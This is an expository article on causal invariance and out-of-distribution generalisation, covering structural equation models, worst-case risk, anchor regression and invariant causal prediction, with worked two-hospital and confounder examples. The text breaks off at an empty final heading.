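# Causal invariance and out-of-distribution generalisation: structural equation models and invariant feature selection

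## Predicting in environments that were not in the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of predicting well on data that follow a different distribution from the training data. A statistical model estimates how a target variable Y (a diagnosis, a price, the activity of a gene) is related to a set of features X, and the usual guarantees apply only to new cases from the same distribution. In practice, new cases often come from a different one. For example, a model fitted to one hospital's patients can make larger errors at another hospital with different patients and machines. One family of remedies is based on causal invariance. The relation between a target and its direct causes tends to stay the same when other parts of a system change, whereas its relation to variables that are merely correlated with it often does not. This gives some reason to look for predictors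 among the causes. The statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen, Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters developed much of the theory with their co-authors.

In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) defines the problem using two collections of environments. An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of features and target, such as a hospital, a country, a period or an experiment. Machine-learning researchers also call it a domain, and they use "domain generalisation" for predicting in a new domain after training on several others. The collection E contains the environments that supplied data, and F contains all of E and usually many more. For example, if the data come from ten countries, F could be every country in the world. If economic data are divided into blocks of time, F includes future blocks. In a new environment, the forecaster sees the features but not the target.

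Sometimes E contains only one environment. In one of Bühlmann's examples, the task is to predict when a plant of the species *Arabidopsis thaliana* will flower after someone knocks out one of its genes. The features are the activity of 21,326 genes, and all the data come from plants that nobody has interfered with.

F needs some limit, because if a new environment could differ from the old ones in any way, the old data would be useless. In *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, Weichwald and Peters (2020) make this point about differences between experimental subjects. Structural equation models limit F by describing how environments may differ.

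### Structural equation models and interventions

A structural equation model (SEM) is a set of assignments, one per variable, that generate each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The direct causes in the target's assignment are its causal parents. Unlike an ordinary equation, an assignment has a direction. The online tutorial *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023) uses the example T := f(A, N), where T is temperature, A is altitude and N is noise. Altitude is the parent because carrying a thermometer up a mountain changes its reading, but warming the thermometer does not change its altitude.

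Weichwald and Peters give a system small enough to follow by hand, with independent standard-normal noise terms:

Z2 := N2
Z1 := Z2 + N1
Z3 := Z1 + 5·Z2 + N3

An intervention changes one or more assignments and leaves the rest alone. A do-intervention fixes a variable's value, as when a broken laboratory machine prints the same number for every patient. Under do(Z1 := a), the second line becomes Z1 := a. Z2 does not change, because Z1 is not one of its causes, and the mean of Z3 becomes a. A shift intervention adds a term instead, as when a machine reads two units too high. The second line becomes Z1 := Z2 + N1 + c, so Z1 still varies with Z2 but is shifted by c, and the shift carries through to Z3. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, suggest that softer interventions of this sort may be more realistic in some applications.

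The same system can illustrate a hidden confounder, which is an unobserved variable that influences both a feature and the target. Suppose Z3 is the target, Z1 is the only recorded feature, and Z2 is unmeasured. In the distribution that Weichwald and Peters derive, Z1 has variance 2 and its covariance with Z3 is 7, so the regression slope is 3.5. An analyst who observes Z1 = a should predict 3.5a for Z3, which will be right on average, but if someone *sets* Z1 to a, Z3 will average a. The whole difference comes from Z2, which influences both variables in the observed data but no longer influences Z1 when Z1 is set by intervention.

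An analyst can treat a new environment as an intervention without knowing which variables the intervention acted on. In the framework of Peters and colleagues, the analyst needs to know only which data came from which environment, provided that the intervention did not act on the target itself or on any hidden confounder.

"Predicting well" across many environments also needs a definition. Most of this work uses worst-case risk, the largest expected loss of a predictor over a stated class of test distributions. A predictor with error 0.7 in nine countries and 4 in the tenth has a worst-case risk of 4. For linear predictors and squared error, the task is to find the coefficients b that solve

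min over b of max over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²],

where the superscript e marks the environment. Choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk goes by the name of distributional robustness, and the choice depends heavily on F. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, describe two extremes. If the class contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares; if it contains all interventions on the features, the solution is the vector of causal coefficients.

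### Changes in the features and changes in the relation

The joint distribution of features and target is the product of the distribution of the features and the distribution of the target given the features. Environments can differ in either factor. Suppose a model trained at one hospital predicts risk from age, and a second hospital has older patients but the same risk at each age. If the model's predictions were correct at each age, they remain correct. If they were only approximate, for example because the model fits a straight line to a curve, they can become less accurate overall. If instead the risk at a given age has changed, the model may be wrong for nearly everyone at the second hospital.

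The relation between the features and the target may change for some sets of features and not for others. A set of features is invariant if the conditional distribution of the target Y given those features is the same in every environment considered. According to Bühlmann, the causal parents of Y form an invariant set if the environment does not act directly on Y and does not alter the mechanism between the features and Y. The environment may change the distribution of the features in any other way. The proof, which Bühlmann calls trivial, is that the distribution of Y given its parents depends only on the function in its assignment and on the noise, and neither changes between environments.

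Weichwald and Peters imagine two subjects in a reaction-time experiment, a left-handed person who has just had dinner and a trained racing driver about to start a race. Their brain signals may have quite different joint and individual distributions, but the signals that cause a fast reaction could still affect reaction time in the same way in both people. This is an assumption, and it might be false for a particular experiment.

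*Causality*, a set of lecture slides (Peters, 2016), describes real yeast data covering 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples with a deleted gene. Peters and colleagues found that the activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more in the deletion data than in the ordinary data, although none of the deletions hit that gene. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differs significantly between the two sets of data. For some other pairs of genes, the conditional distribution did change. A non-significant difference is weak evidence of a constant relation, and Peters and colleagues claim only that invariance holds at least approximately here.

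### An example with two features

The cost of a change in the relation is easy to calculate in a system with one cause and one effect of the target:

X1 has mean 0 and variance 1
Y := X1 + N_Y
X2 := Y + N_2 + A

Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and of X1. X1 is the only causal parent of Y. A is +1 in one training environment and −1 in the other, with equal amounts of data from each. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 an exposure that worsens it, X2 a blood value that rises with severity, and A the calibration offset of each hospital's machine.

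Pooled least squares is ordinary regression on the data of both environments together, ignoring which environment each point came from. In the pooled data, A looks like one more noise term with variance 1. Subtracting X1 from Y leaves N_Y, and subtracting X1 from X2 leaves N_Y + N_2 + A. The second quantity has variance 3 and its covariance with N_Y is 1, so the best coefficient is 1/3. The predictor is therefore

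X1 + (1/3)(X2 − X1) = (2/3)X1 + (1/3)X2.

The residual is (2/3)N_Y − (1/3)N_2 − (1/3)A, with mean square 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The causal predictor, which uses X1 alone, leaves N_Y unexplained and has error 1. Adding an effect of the target to the features therefore removes a third of the error on the training distribution. If the next patients come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, there is no reason to leave that feature out. For prediction within a single distribution, Peters advises in the slides, "Don't worry (too much) about causality!"

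If a third hospital has the offset A = d, the pooled predictor's error there is 4/9 + 1/9 + d²/9 = (5 + d²)/9. The X1 predictor's error stays at 1 because it does not use X2.

| Offset d in the new environment | Error of (2/3)X1 + (1/3)X2 | Error of X1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1 |

The two predictors have equal risk at d = 2 and d = −2, twice as far from zero as either training environment. If F allows offsets up to 1 in either direction, pooled least squares has a worst-case risk of 2/3, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. If F allows offsets up to 3, the worst-case risk of pooled least squares rises to 14/9, while that of the causal predictor stays at 1. The causal predictor is therefore better only when large shifts have to be considered, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues observe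 that shifts in practice are seldom arbitrarily large.

In the same system, shifting X1 by any amount changes the distribution of both features but not their relation to Y. The shift harms neither predictor, because the pooled coefficients add up to 1 and the shift cancels. A do-intervention that fixes X2 at c is worse for the pooled predictor than a shift. Its error becomes (10 + c²)/9, which is above 1 even at c = 0, because the blood value no longer carries any information about the disease but still gets a third of the weight. Using only causal parents does not protect against an intervention that adds s to Y itself, because this changes the target's own mechanism and so breaks the conditions for invariance. The causal predictor's error rises to 1 + s², while the pooled predictor, with A = 0, does better at (5 + 4s²)/9, since X2 reflects part of the change in Y.

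If the analyst mixes the two hospitals and holds out patients at random, the estimated error is about 2/3, which gives no sign of a problem. The problem shows up when the analyst uses the environment labels to fit at one hospital and test at the other. Least squares with an intercept, fitted only to data from the A = +1 hospital, gives (X1 + X2 − 1)/2, which has error 1/2 there and 3/2 at the other hospital. Regression on X1 alone has error 1 at both. Weichwald and Peters recommend holding out a whole environment at a time, and they illustrate this with nearly the same structure: a cause X1, a target Y, and a feature X2 that Y influences through an unobserved variable whose distribution varies from subject to subject.

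### From Haavelmo to inference from invariance

In 1943, long before researchers spoke of environments and domains, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo observed that causal relations survive interventions. His paper dealt with systems of simultaneous economic equations. The coefficients in such a system generally differ from the regression slopes in the data, and he asked what they could then mean. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, recounts Haavelmo's answer, which concerned government planning. Suppose a government decides to hold national income at a given level by adjusting its own spending. The equation for income changes because it now contains government expenditure. The equations for consumption and private investment stay the same, so an economist can use them to predict consumption under the new policy.

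Pearl considers this step, changing one equation and keeping all the others, to be the basis of every formalism of causal inference in current use. In 1960 Strotz and Wold turned it into deleting the equation, which led to the modern do-intervention. Pearl did much to build that formalism, so he is not a neutral historian of it. He says that historians usually read the 1943 paper as a contribution to statistics. According to *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, Haavelmo's work also separated two easily confused questions: what a causal parameter is (the effect of varying one input while the others stay fixed) and whether the available data can identify it.

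Bühlmann summarises Haavelmo's observation as an implication from causal variables to invariance, so someone who already knows the causes can conclude that the relation will hold up. By his account, the reverse step, from invariance to causes, came only with his paper with Peters and Meinshausen, published in a journal in 2016. They acknowledge that the invariance of causal models was well known, under names such as autonomy, modularity and stability. They claim as new its use for inference, in which one compares environments to see which relations stay constant and draws conclusions about the causes from that (invariant causal prediction, or ICP). Bühlmann guesses that this step took so long because invariance is much easier to detect with modern large-scale data.

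However, an invariant set of features is not necessarily causal. If the environments do not really differ, every set is invariant, so comparing environments cannot identify the causes. Even real differences may not be enough. In the two-hospital example, X1 passes the test, but so does the empty set, because disease severity has the same distribution at both hospitals.

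## Interventions in a structural equation model as the set of possible test distributions

An analyst who cannot identify the causes by comparing environments can still ask which predictor would be safest if the environment changed. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, a short workshop paper, tied this question to causal coefficients. By the account in the tutorial *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation*, which summarises his paper, the starting point is a general problem:

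min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))].

Here f_θ is a predictor with parameters θ, ℓ is the loss, and 𝒬 is the class of distributions that the analyst thinks the test data might follow. The supremum (sup) is like a maximum but also covers cases in which the loss keeps growing without reaching a largest value. Worst-case risk over a collection of countries is one instance of this problem, with a linear predictor and squared error.

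The solution depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. In this version, 𝒬 contains every distribution that a do-intervention on all the features at once can produce.

### The causal coefficients as the worst-case solution

Suppose the target's assignment is linear, Y := X·β + N_Y. The vector β holds the causal coefficients, with a zero for every feature that is not a causal parent of Y, and the noise N_Y has mean 0 and variance σ². Someone now sets the whole feature vector to a. The target becomes a·β + N_Y, while a predictor with coefficients b gives a·b, so the prediction error is a·(β − b) + N_Y. The first part of this error is a constant and the noise has mean zero, so the cross term disappears when the error is squared and averaged:

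E[(Y − X·b)²] = (a·(β − b))² + σ².

If b = β, the first term is zero whatever a is, and the loss is always σ². If b ≠ β, take a = t(β − b) for some number t. The first term is then t²‖β − b‖⁴, which grows without limit as t grows. Every predictor except the causal one therefore has an infinite worst-case risk.

In the disease example, where X1 was an exposure, X2 a blood value and Y := X1 + N_Y, the causal coefficients are (1, 0) and pooled least squares gave (2/3, 1/3). If an intervention sets the features to (a1, a2), the pooled predictor has a loss of (a1 − a2)²/9 + 1, which is 5 at (3, −3) and 401 at (30, −30). When a1 = a2, both predictors have a loss of 1, so a non-causal predictor does not fail under every intervention.

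The formula also shows that σ² is the lowest achievable loss at each a separately. Within this class the causal predictor is never worse than any other linear predictor, so optimising for the worst case does not increase the loss under any other intervention in the class. The same argument applies to a nonlinear function f. If Y := f(X) + N_Y, the best prediction after setting X to a is f(a), for every a. The causal predictor does lose accuracy on the training distribution, which does not belong to the class.

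### Dropping the conditions one at a time

The theorem assumes that the interventions do not change Y's assignment, that they set every feature, and that they can be arbitrarily strong, but these assumptions are not equally important.

The most important assumption is that interventions leave Y's assignment unchanged. Suppose the new environment also adds a constant s to Y. The loss becomes (a·(β − b) + s)² + σ². If |s| ≤ S, the causal predictor has a worst-case risk of S² + σ², while every other predictor's is still infinite. The causal predictor therefore still minimises worst-case risk, although another predictor may now do better in a particular environment. If s has no bound, all predictors have infinite worst-case risk, so this criterion no longer favours any of them. A change in the coefficients is more damaging. If β can become another vector β′, even the old causal predictor has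 a loss of (a·(β′ − β))² + σ², which is unbounded. No single predictor has finite worst-case risk under unlimited interventions with both β and β′.

Suppose the interventions in the disease example fix only the exposure X1 and leave the blood value X2 to respond as usual, with a correctly calibrated machine in every hospital. The best predictor is then (X1 + X2)/2, and its error is 1/2 however extreme the exposure becomes. This is half the error of the causal predictor, because X2 still carries information about the noise in Y. If the interventions instead fix only X2, the causal predictor is again the unique solution. Interventions therefore need not set every feature, but they must break the non-causal associations that a predictor could otherwise exploit. In this example, the only such association runs through X2.

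Limiting the strength of the interventions does not change the solution when they are do-interventions on all the features. If the length of a cannot exceed r, the worst-case risk is r² times the squared length of β − b, plus σ², which is still smallest at b = β. The limit only reduces the excess risk when b differs from β. With r = 1, the pooled predictor in the disease example has a worst-case risk of 1.22, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. A limit on strength does change the solution when the interventions are shifts, because after a shift the features still vary with whatever influenced them before.

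### What a hidden confounder changes

So far the noise in Y has been independent of its causal parents. A hidden confounder breaks this independence in the training data. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, analyse this case with the model

H := ε_H
X := h2(H, ε_X)
Y := f(X) + h1(H, ε_Y),

where H is the hidden confounder and f is the causal function. Let ξ stand for h1(H, ε_Y), the part of Y that does not come from X, and let it have mean zero. For any predictor g, and any intervention on the features, the expected squared error is

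E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))].

The first term is the error added by departing from the causal function. The second is the same under every intervention. The third can be negative if X and ξ are dependent, which is how an ordinary regression can predict better than the causal function on the training distribution. An intervention that makes X independent of H sets the third term to zero. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-removing, and a do-intervention on all the features is an example.

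If the class contains even one confounding-removing intervention, the causal function provably minimises the worst-case error over the class. This is because no predictor can have an error below Var(ξ) under that intervention, and the causal function has an error of exactly Var(ξ) under every intervention in the class.

Christiansen and colleagues' model also covers cases in which some features are effects of the target. In the disease example, the noise N_Y influences Y and, through Y, the blood value, so we can relabel it as a hidden confounder of the two. The relabelled model produces the same training distribution and the same distributions under interventions that shift the blood value. Christiansen and colleagues use the model only to generate training and test distributions and do not require its other causal implications to be true. They do not allow direct interventions on Y.

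In the three-variable system from Weichwald and Peters, let Z2 again be hidden, with Z1 := Z2 + N1 as the only feature and Z3 := Z1 + 5·Z2 + N3 as the target. The causal slope is 1, but regression gives 3.5. On the training distribution, the regression slope has an error of 13.5 and the causal slope has an error of 26, which is the variance of 5·Z2 + N3. Under an intervention that sets Z1 to a, a predictor with slope b has an error of (1 − b)²a² + 26. The slope with the smallest worst-case error is therefore 1, just as it would be without a confounder.

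That slope is difficult to learn. Suppose a second system has no hidden variable, Z1 is normal with variance 2, and Z3 := 3.5·Z1 + N, with N independent normal noise of variance 13.5. The variances of Z1 and Z3 are 2 and 38 and their covariance is 7, as in the first system. Both systems therefore produce the same normal distribution for the observed variables, and no amount of training data from it can distinguish them. But the worst-case solution in the second system is 3.5, so an analyst who picked the wrong system would have an unlimited worst-case risk.

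A second environment can resolve this. If something raises Z1 by 2 without acting directly on Z2 or Z3, the mean of Z3 rises by 2 in the first system and by 7 in the second. Dividing the change in the target's mean by the change in the feature's mean gives the correct causal slope in each case, 1 in the first and 3.5 in the second. Economists call a variable that acts like this an instrument. With several features, a linear model needs at least as many instruments as features, and they must move the features in sufficiently different directions. As Bühlmann points out, the method also assumes that the instrument does not directly influence the target or the hidden confounder. An analyst cannot take this for granted when the instrument is as broad as a country or a hospital.

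### Smaller classes of interventions

Do-interventions on every feature are an extreme description of how one hospital or year differs from another. Shifts are milder, and they preserve the confounding. If a new environment adds c to Z1 in the first system above, a predictor with slope b has an error of

(6 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²c².

At b = 1 this is 26 for every c. At b = 3.5 it is 13.5 + 6.25c². If shifts of any size are possible, the worst-case solution is again the causal slope; Christiansen and colleagues prove this for linear predictors whenever the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction of the feature space. If shifts cannot exceed C in either direction, minimising the formula at c = C gives

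b = (7 + C²)/(2 + C²).

This slope is 3.5 when C = 0 and approaches 1 as C grows. When C is the square root of 2 (about 1.41), which is one standard deviation of Z1 in the training data, the slope is 2.25.

| Shift c in the new environment | Error with slope 3.5 (regression) | Error with slope 2.25 | Error with slope 1 (causal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 26 |
| 1.41 | 26 | 19.8 | 26 |
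| 2 | 38.5 | 22.9 | 26 |
| 3 | 69.8 | 30.7 | 26 |
| 5 | 169.8 | 55.7 | 26 |

At a shift of 1.41, the regression slope and the causal slope have the same error, and the intermediate slope of 2.25 has a clearly lower error than both. But the intermediate slope is not a causal effect, since setting Z1 to 1 makes Z3 average 1, not 2.25. It comes only with a guarantee about prediction error under shifts of limited size. Weak causal inference provides this kind of guarantee for a stated class of interventions, without claiming to have recovered the true causes.

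Christiansen and colleagues show that if the real interventions all lie inside the class that the analyst assumed, the worst-case solution for that class does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case. If some lie outside it, the solution can do worse. In the table, the slope of 2.25 has some margin, since it beats the causal slope up to a shift of about 2.45, but beyond that it loses by a growing amount. They also show that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4·Var(ξ) under every intervention in the class. This bound can be loose. In this example it is 104, but the mean squared difference between the predictions from slopes 2.25 and 1 reaches only 6.25.

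### Diluted causality

Bühlmann writes that these methods infer causal effects under strong assumptions. Under weaker and perhaps more realistic assumptions, he writes, they still give a "diluted form of causality", a term he credits to Ed George. He argues that this is often more meaningful than the output of ordinary regression or classification.

The definition of the diluted causes of Y relies on invariance. An anchor variable is an observed variable, such as an environment label, that affects the system and is not affected by it. In a linear model, some coefficient vectors b give a residual Y − X·b whose distribution stays the same under shifts of any size in the directions in which the anchor variables act. The diluted causes are the features with non-zero coefficients in the vector that has the smallest prediction error among these. If the anchor variables are valid instruments and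 there are enough of them, this vector is the vector of causal coefficients.

When they are not valid instruments, the vector can still be useful. Suppose a hospital's funding A raises the number of nurses X and also improves recovery Y in other ways:

X := A + N_X
Y := X + 0.5·A + N_Y.

The causal coefficient of X is 1, but Y − X still changes with funding. Y − 1.5·X equals N_Y − 0.5·N_X at every level of funding, so the invariant coefficient is 1.5. An analyst who wants to predict recovery at a much richer hospital from its number of nurses should use 1.5, because the extra nurses there will come with the other benefits of funding. An administrator who hires nurses and changes nothing else should use 1 to predict the effect on recovery.

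The definition can count an effect of the target as a diluted cause. If environments change only the exposure X1 in the disease example, the invariant predictor with the smallest error is (X1 + X2)/2. The blood value X2 has a non-zero coefficient, so it is a diluted cause of the disease, but lowering it with a drug would not affect the disease. "Diluted cause" is therefore best read as describing stability under the shifts that the anchor variables represent, and the word "cause" can mislead readers who take it as advice on what to change.

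Bühlmann settles for this for practical reasons. One of his examples is an advertiser who wants to predict how a user will respond to an advertisement that no similar user has seen. Another is the *Arabidopsis* knock-out problem. He argues that even if a method does not recover the true effects, predictions that beat those of a good regression method help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first. This defence is reasonable when an experiment follows, but weaker when someone acts on the prediction directly, as the example of the nurses shows.

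### Interventions compared with a ball around the training distribution

Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation also minimise a worst-case risk, but they usually build the class 𝒬 without causal assumptions. They take the training distribution P0, choose a distance measure D and a radius ρ, and let 𝒬 be the ball of all distributions P with D(P, P0) ≤ ρ. Common choices of D are f-divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Wasserstein distance. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, while the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

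A class of interventions and a ball around the training distribution can contain very different distributions. If Z1 has a continuous distribution in training, the value a has probability zero there, so the distribution under do(Z1 := a) has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution and lies outside every Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius. A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with new feature values, but it also contains many that no intervention on the features could produce. In the confounded system, an intervention that shifts Z1 by c also shifts Z3 by c, so every data point moves up by c in both. Moving every point up by c in Z1 and down by c in Z3 gives a distribution at the same Wasserstein distance from the training distribution. The first change leaves the causal predictor's error at 26, while the second raises it to 26 + 4c².

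Suppose the class contains only the translations in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, so that Z1 and Z3 can each move in any direction. In the worst case, a translation adds ρ²(1 + b²) to the error, and the best slope is 7/(2 + ρ²). Like the solution for limited shifts, this slope starts at 3.5, but it approaches 0 as the class grows, whereas the slope for shifts of Z1 approaches 1. If the target can move freely on its own, the feature gives no protection and it is safest to ignore it. This conclusion does not hold for the causal class, which rests on the substantial assumption that the target moves only through its own assignment. When that assumption is false, the ball may describe the possible changes better.

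The approaches also differ in the information they need. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) presents a method that guards against poor performance on any sufficiently large subpopulation, without needing labels for subpopulation membership. Its discussion of related work gives this as the main contrast with the causal methods, which assume that the analyst knows the environments or groups. The drawback of working without labels is that the method considers only subpopulations of the training distribution, which cannot contain feature values that never occur in training.

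With labels, an analyst can estimate which directions of change are likely from the differences between training environments. For this reason, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, describe the causal class as data-driven, whereas the class used in traditional robust optimisation is specified in advance. They note that existing causal methods guarantee robustness to changes of limited size only in linear settings. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, apply the approach beyond regression to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker chooses among actions and receives a reward.

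### When training data determine the worst-case solution

The training distribution and the chosen radius determine the whole ball, but the class of intervention distributions depends on the SEM, and several SEMs can fit the same training data. Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask when an analyst can find the worst-case solution without knowing which SEM is true. They say that distribution generalisation is possible if, for any positive tolerance, there is a single predictor whose worst-case risk under *every* model that fits the training distribution is within that tolerance of the lowest achievable under that model. Generalisation is impossible in the example with causal slopes 1 and 3.5 and unlimited do-interventions, because any predictor has infinite worst-case risk under at least one of the two models.

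Most of their positive results start from the assumption that the training distribution determines the causal function f wherever training data can occur. Valid instruments can secure this. It is still not enough if the interventions are unrestricted. Suppose that doctors in a new hospital set the dose of a drug, X, in proportion to a severity H that they can see but that the records do not contain. In a simplified version of the counterexample that Christiansen and colleagues give, the outcome is Y := βX + H/σ + ε_Y, and H also influences X during training. The number σ sets the scale of H, and it has no influence on the training distribution. If the new doctors choose X := i·H for some constant i, then H = X/i and the outcome becomes

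Y = (β + 1/(iσ))X + ε_Y.

The best slope for this hospital depends on σ, so no training data from the old hospitals can determine it, even if the analyst knows β exactly.

To rule this out, they restrict the class in one of two ways. Either it contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, or all its interventions preserve the confounding, which means the hidden variable enters the features only in the way it did before. Shifts satisfy the second condition. If either condition holds and the interventions produce only feature values that could also occur in training data, knowing f on those values is enough to generalise. This result does not require linearity. It also covers test distributions in which the causal function is not the worst-case solution, because the training distribution then determines how X and Y will behave after each shift.

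Generalising to feature values outside the training range is harder. Suppose the analyst has patients aged 20 to 60 and assumes only that f is continuous. Many continuous functions agree up to 60 and then diverge, so for any predictor there is a model that fits the training distribution but under which the predictor's error at 70 is arbitrarily large. Generalisation is impossible even though the analyst knows f perfectly between 20 and 60. It becomes possible if the values of f inside the range determine its values outside, as they do when f is assumed to be linear.

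Bounding the slope of f gives an intermediate result. Let K be the largest possible slope and δ the largest distance from a test value to the nearest training value. If all the interventions remove the confounding, a predictor that equals f on the training range and has slope at most K has a worst-case risk within 4δ²K² of the best possible. With K = 0.1 per year, this bound is 1 when testing on patients up to age 65 and 16 when testing up to age 80. The guarantee is therefore informative near the training data but soon becomes useless further away.

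Christiansen and colleagues propose a method called NILE, which uses an instrument to fit a smooth curve over the observed range and extends it as a straight line beyond both ends. Under their assumptions, the fitted function converges to the causal function as the sample grows. They say that other extrapolation rules could replace the straight line, which is an assumption that cannot be tested on the training data.

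Their last impossibility result bears most directly on domain generalisation. Suppose that the environment influences the features through an unknown continuous function, that there is hidden confounding, that f is linear, and that the test environments lie outside the training range. Models that fit the training data can then differ in how far the new environments shift the features. If the shift is small, a slope close to the regression slope is best, but if it is large, only the causal slope is safe. Any predictor other than f can therefore have an arbitrarily large excess risk, though f itself may be far from the best choice if the shift is small.

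An unseen hospital presents much the same problem when the environment variable is just a label. The first ten labels don't determine how the eleventh hospital will change the features, and if it produces feature values outside the training range, the model must also extrapolate. Some further assumption has to connect the new environment to the old ones. In linear models, one can assume that the shifts are limited in strength and occur only in directions already seen in training. Anchor regression then minimises the worst-case risk, even when the causal coefficients remain unknown. Real training environments may not vary enough for such results. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, say that training data rarely satisfy the conditions that would determine the worst-case risk, and they study the case in which the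 data determine it only in part.

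## Selecting features by testing for invariance

The causal coefficients are the safest choice when interventions can be strong, but an analyst rarely knows which features are the causal parents. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP) for this problem. The parents form an invariant set if no environment acts directly on the target, but the analyst does not know which set it is, so ICP tries them all:

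1. For each set S of features, including the empty set, test at level α whether the distribution of the target Y given the features in S is the same in every environment.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject. These are the accepted sets.
3. Return the features that belong to all the accepted sets.

The last step is needed because several sets usually pass, and the test does not show which of them is the set of parents. A feature that appears in every passing set must be a parent, because the set of parents is one of them.

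Let S* be the set of parents and Ŝ the set that ICP returns. If the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

S* is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When the test accepts S*, any feature common to all the accepted sets must belong to S*, because S* is one of those sets.

ICP needs no correction for multiple testing, even though it may run thousands of tests, because its guarantee depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly accepting some other set can only shrink the output, and while wrongly rejecting another invariant set may enlarge it, the output still can't grow beyond S*. Peters and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by taking the union of the ordinary regression intervals from all the accepted sets. This union covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

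The guarantee limits how often ICP wrongly selects a variable, but not how often it misses one it should select. A method that always returned the empty set would satisfy the guarantee, because the empty set is a subset of every set. ICP's practical value therefore depends on how often it returns a non-empty set.

### Testing one set in a linear model

With linear assignments and normal noise, a set S of features is invariant when the regression of Y on S has the same intercept, slopes and residual variance in every environment. Peters and colleagues give two tests for this.

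The hold-out test leaves out each environment in turn, fits least squares to the data from all the others, and predicts the target in the one left out. If S is invariant, the vector of prediction errors D should be no larger than noise and uncertainty in the fit can explain, and D′Σ⁻¹D/(nσ̂²) follows an F distribution. Here n is the number of points in the left-out environment, σ̂² is the residual variance estimated from the others, and Σ accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The test rejects S if any environment gives a p-value below α divided by the number of environments.

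The residual test is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. The two tests gave very similar results in the simulations of Peters and colleagues, but the residual test can miss a change in the slopes. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, construct a case with Y := X1 + N_Y and X2 := X1 + U. In the first environment, X1 has variance 1 and U has variance 4; in the second, these variances are swapped. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X2} is not invariant. But the pooled slope is 0.5, and if N_Y has variance 1, the residuals from that line have mean 0 and variance 2.25 in both environments. The residual test therefore accepts {X2} as well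 as {X1}. These sets have no feature in common, so ICP returns the empty set. The hold-out test would detect the change in slope, because a line fitted in one environment has an error variance of 1.8 there and 3.6 in the other.

Comparing only the slopes is not enough either. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a feature is an effect of the target, and the regression of the target on it has slope 1/2 in both environments. The relation differs only in its residual variance, which is 1 in one environment and 1.5 in the other.

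### The two hospitals again

In the disease example, the exposure X1 has variance 1, severity is Y := X1 + N_Y, and the blood value is X2 := Y + N_2 + A, where the offset A is +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. With unlimited data, ICP gives the following results for this system and two variations on it.

| Feature set | Only X2 shifts | X2 shifts, and X1 has variance 4 at one hospital | Only the variance of X1 differs |
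| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty set | accept | reject | reject |
| {X1} | accept | accept | accept |
| {X2} | reject | reject | reject |
| {X1, X2} | reject | reject | accept |
| Output of ICP | nothing | {X1} | {X1} |

When only X2 shifts, the regression of Y on X2 has slope 2/3 at both hospitals, but its intercept is −2/3 at one and +2/3 at the other. With both features, the intercepts are −1/2 and +1/2. The test therefore rejects both sets, correctly excluding the blood value. But the empty set passes because severity does not differ between the hospitals, and that alone makes the output empty.

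Now let X1 have variance 4 at the hospital where A is +1. The variance of Y is then 5 there and 2 at the other hospital, so the test rejects the empty set. {X1} still passes, because Y − X1 equals N_Y at both hospitals. No other set passes, so ICP returns {X1}.

The last column shows that the shift in X2 was not needed to find X1. If the exposure varies more at one hospital and the machines do not differ, {X1, X2} also passes, but only X1 is in both accepted sets. An intervention on a parent can therefore be enough to find that parent, whereas an intervention on an effect of the target only rules out that effect.

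With limited data, the difference must also be large enough to detect. If the data are normal, an F-test at the 5% level needs about 40 patients per hospital to have an 80% chance of distinguishing variances of 2 and 5. If the variance of X1 rose only from 1 to 1.2, the variances of Y would be 2 and 2.2, and the same test would need about 3,500 patients per hospital. With fewer patients, the test would often accept the empty set, and ICP would then return nothing. ICP has low power mainly because a parent appears in the output only if the test rejects *every* set that leaves it out.

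### What identification requires

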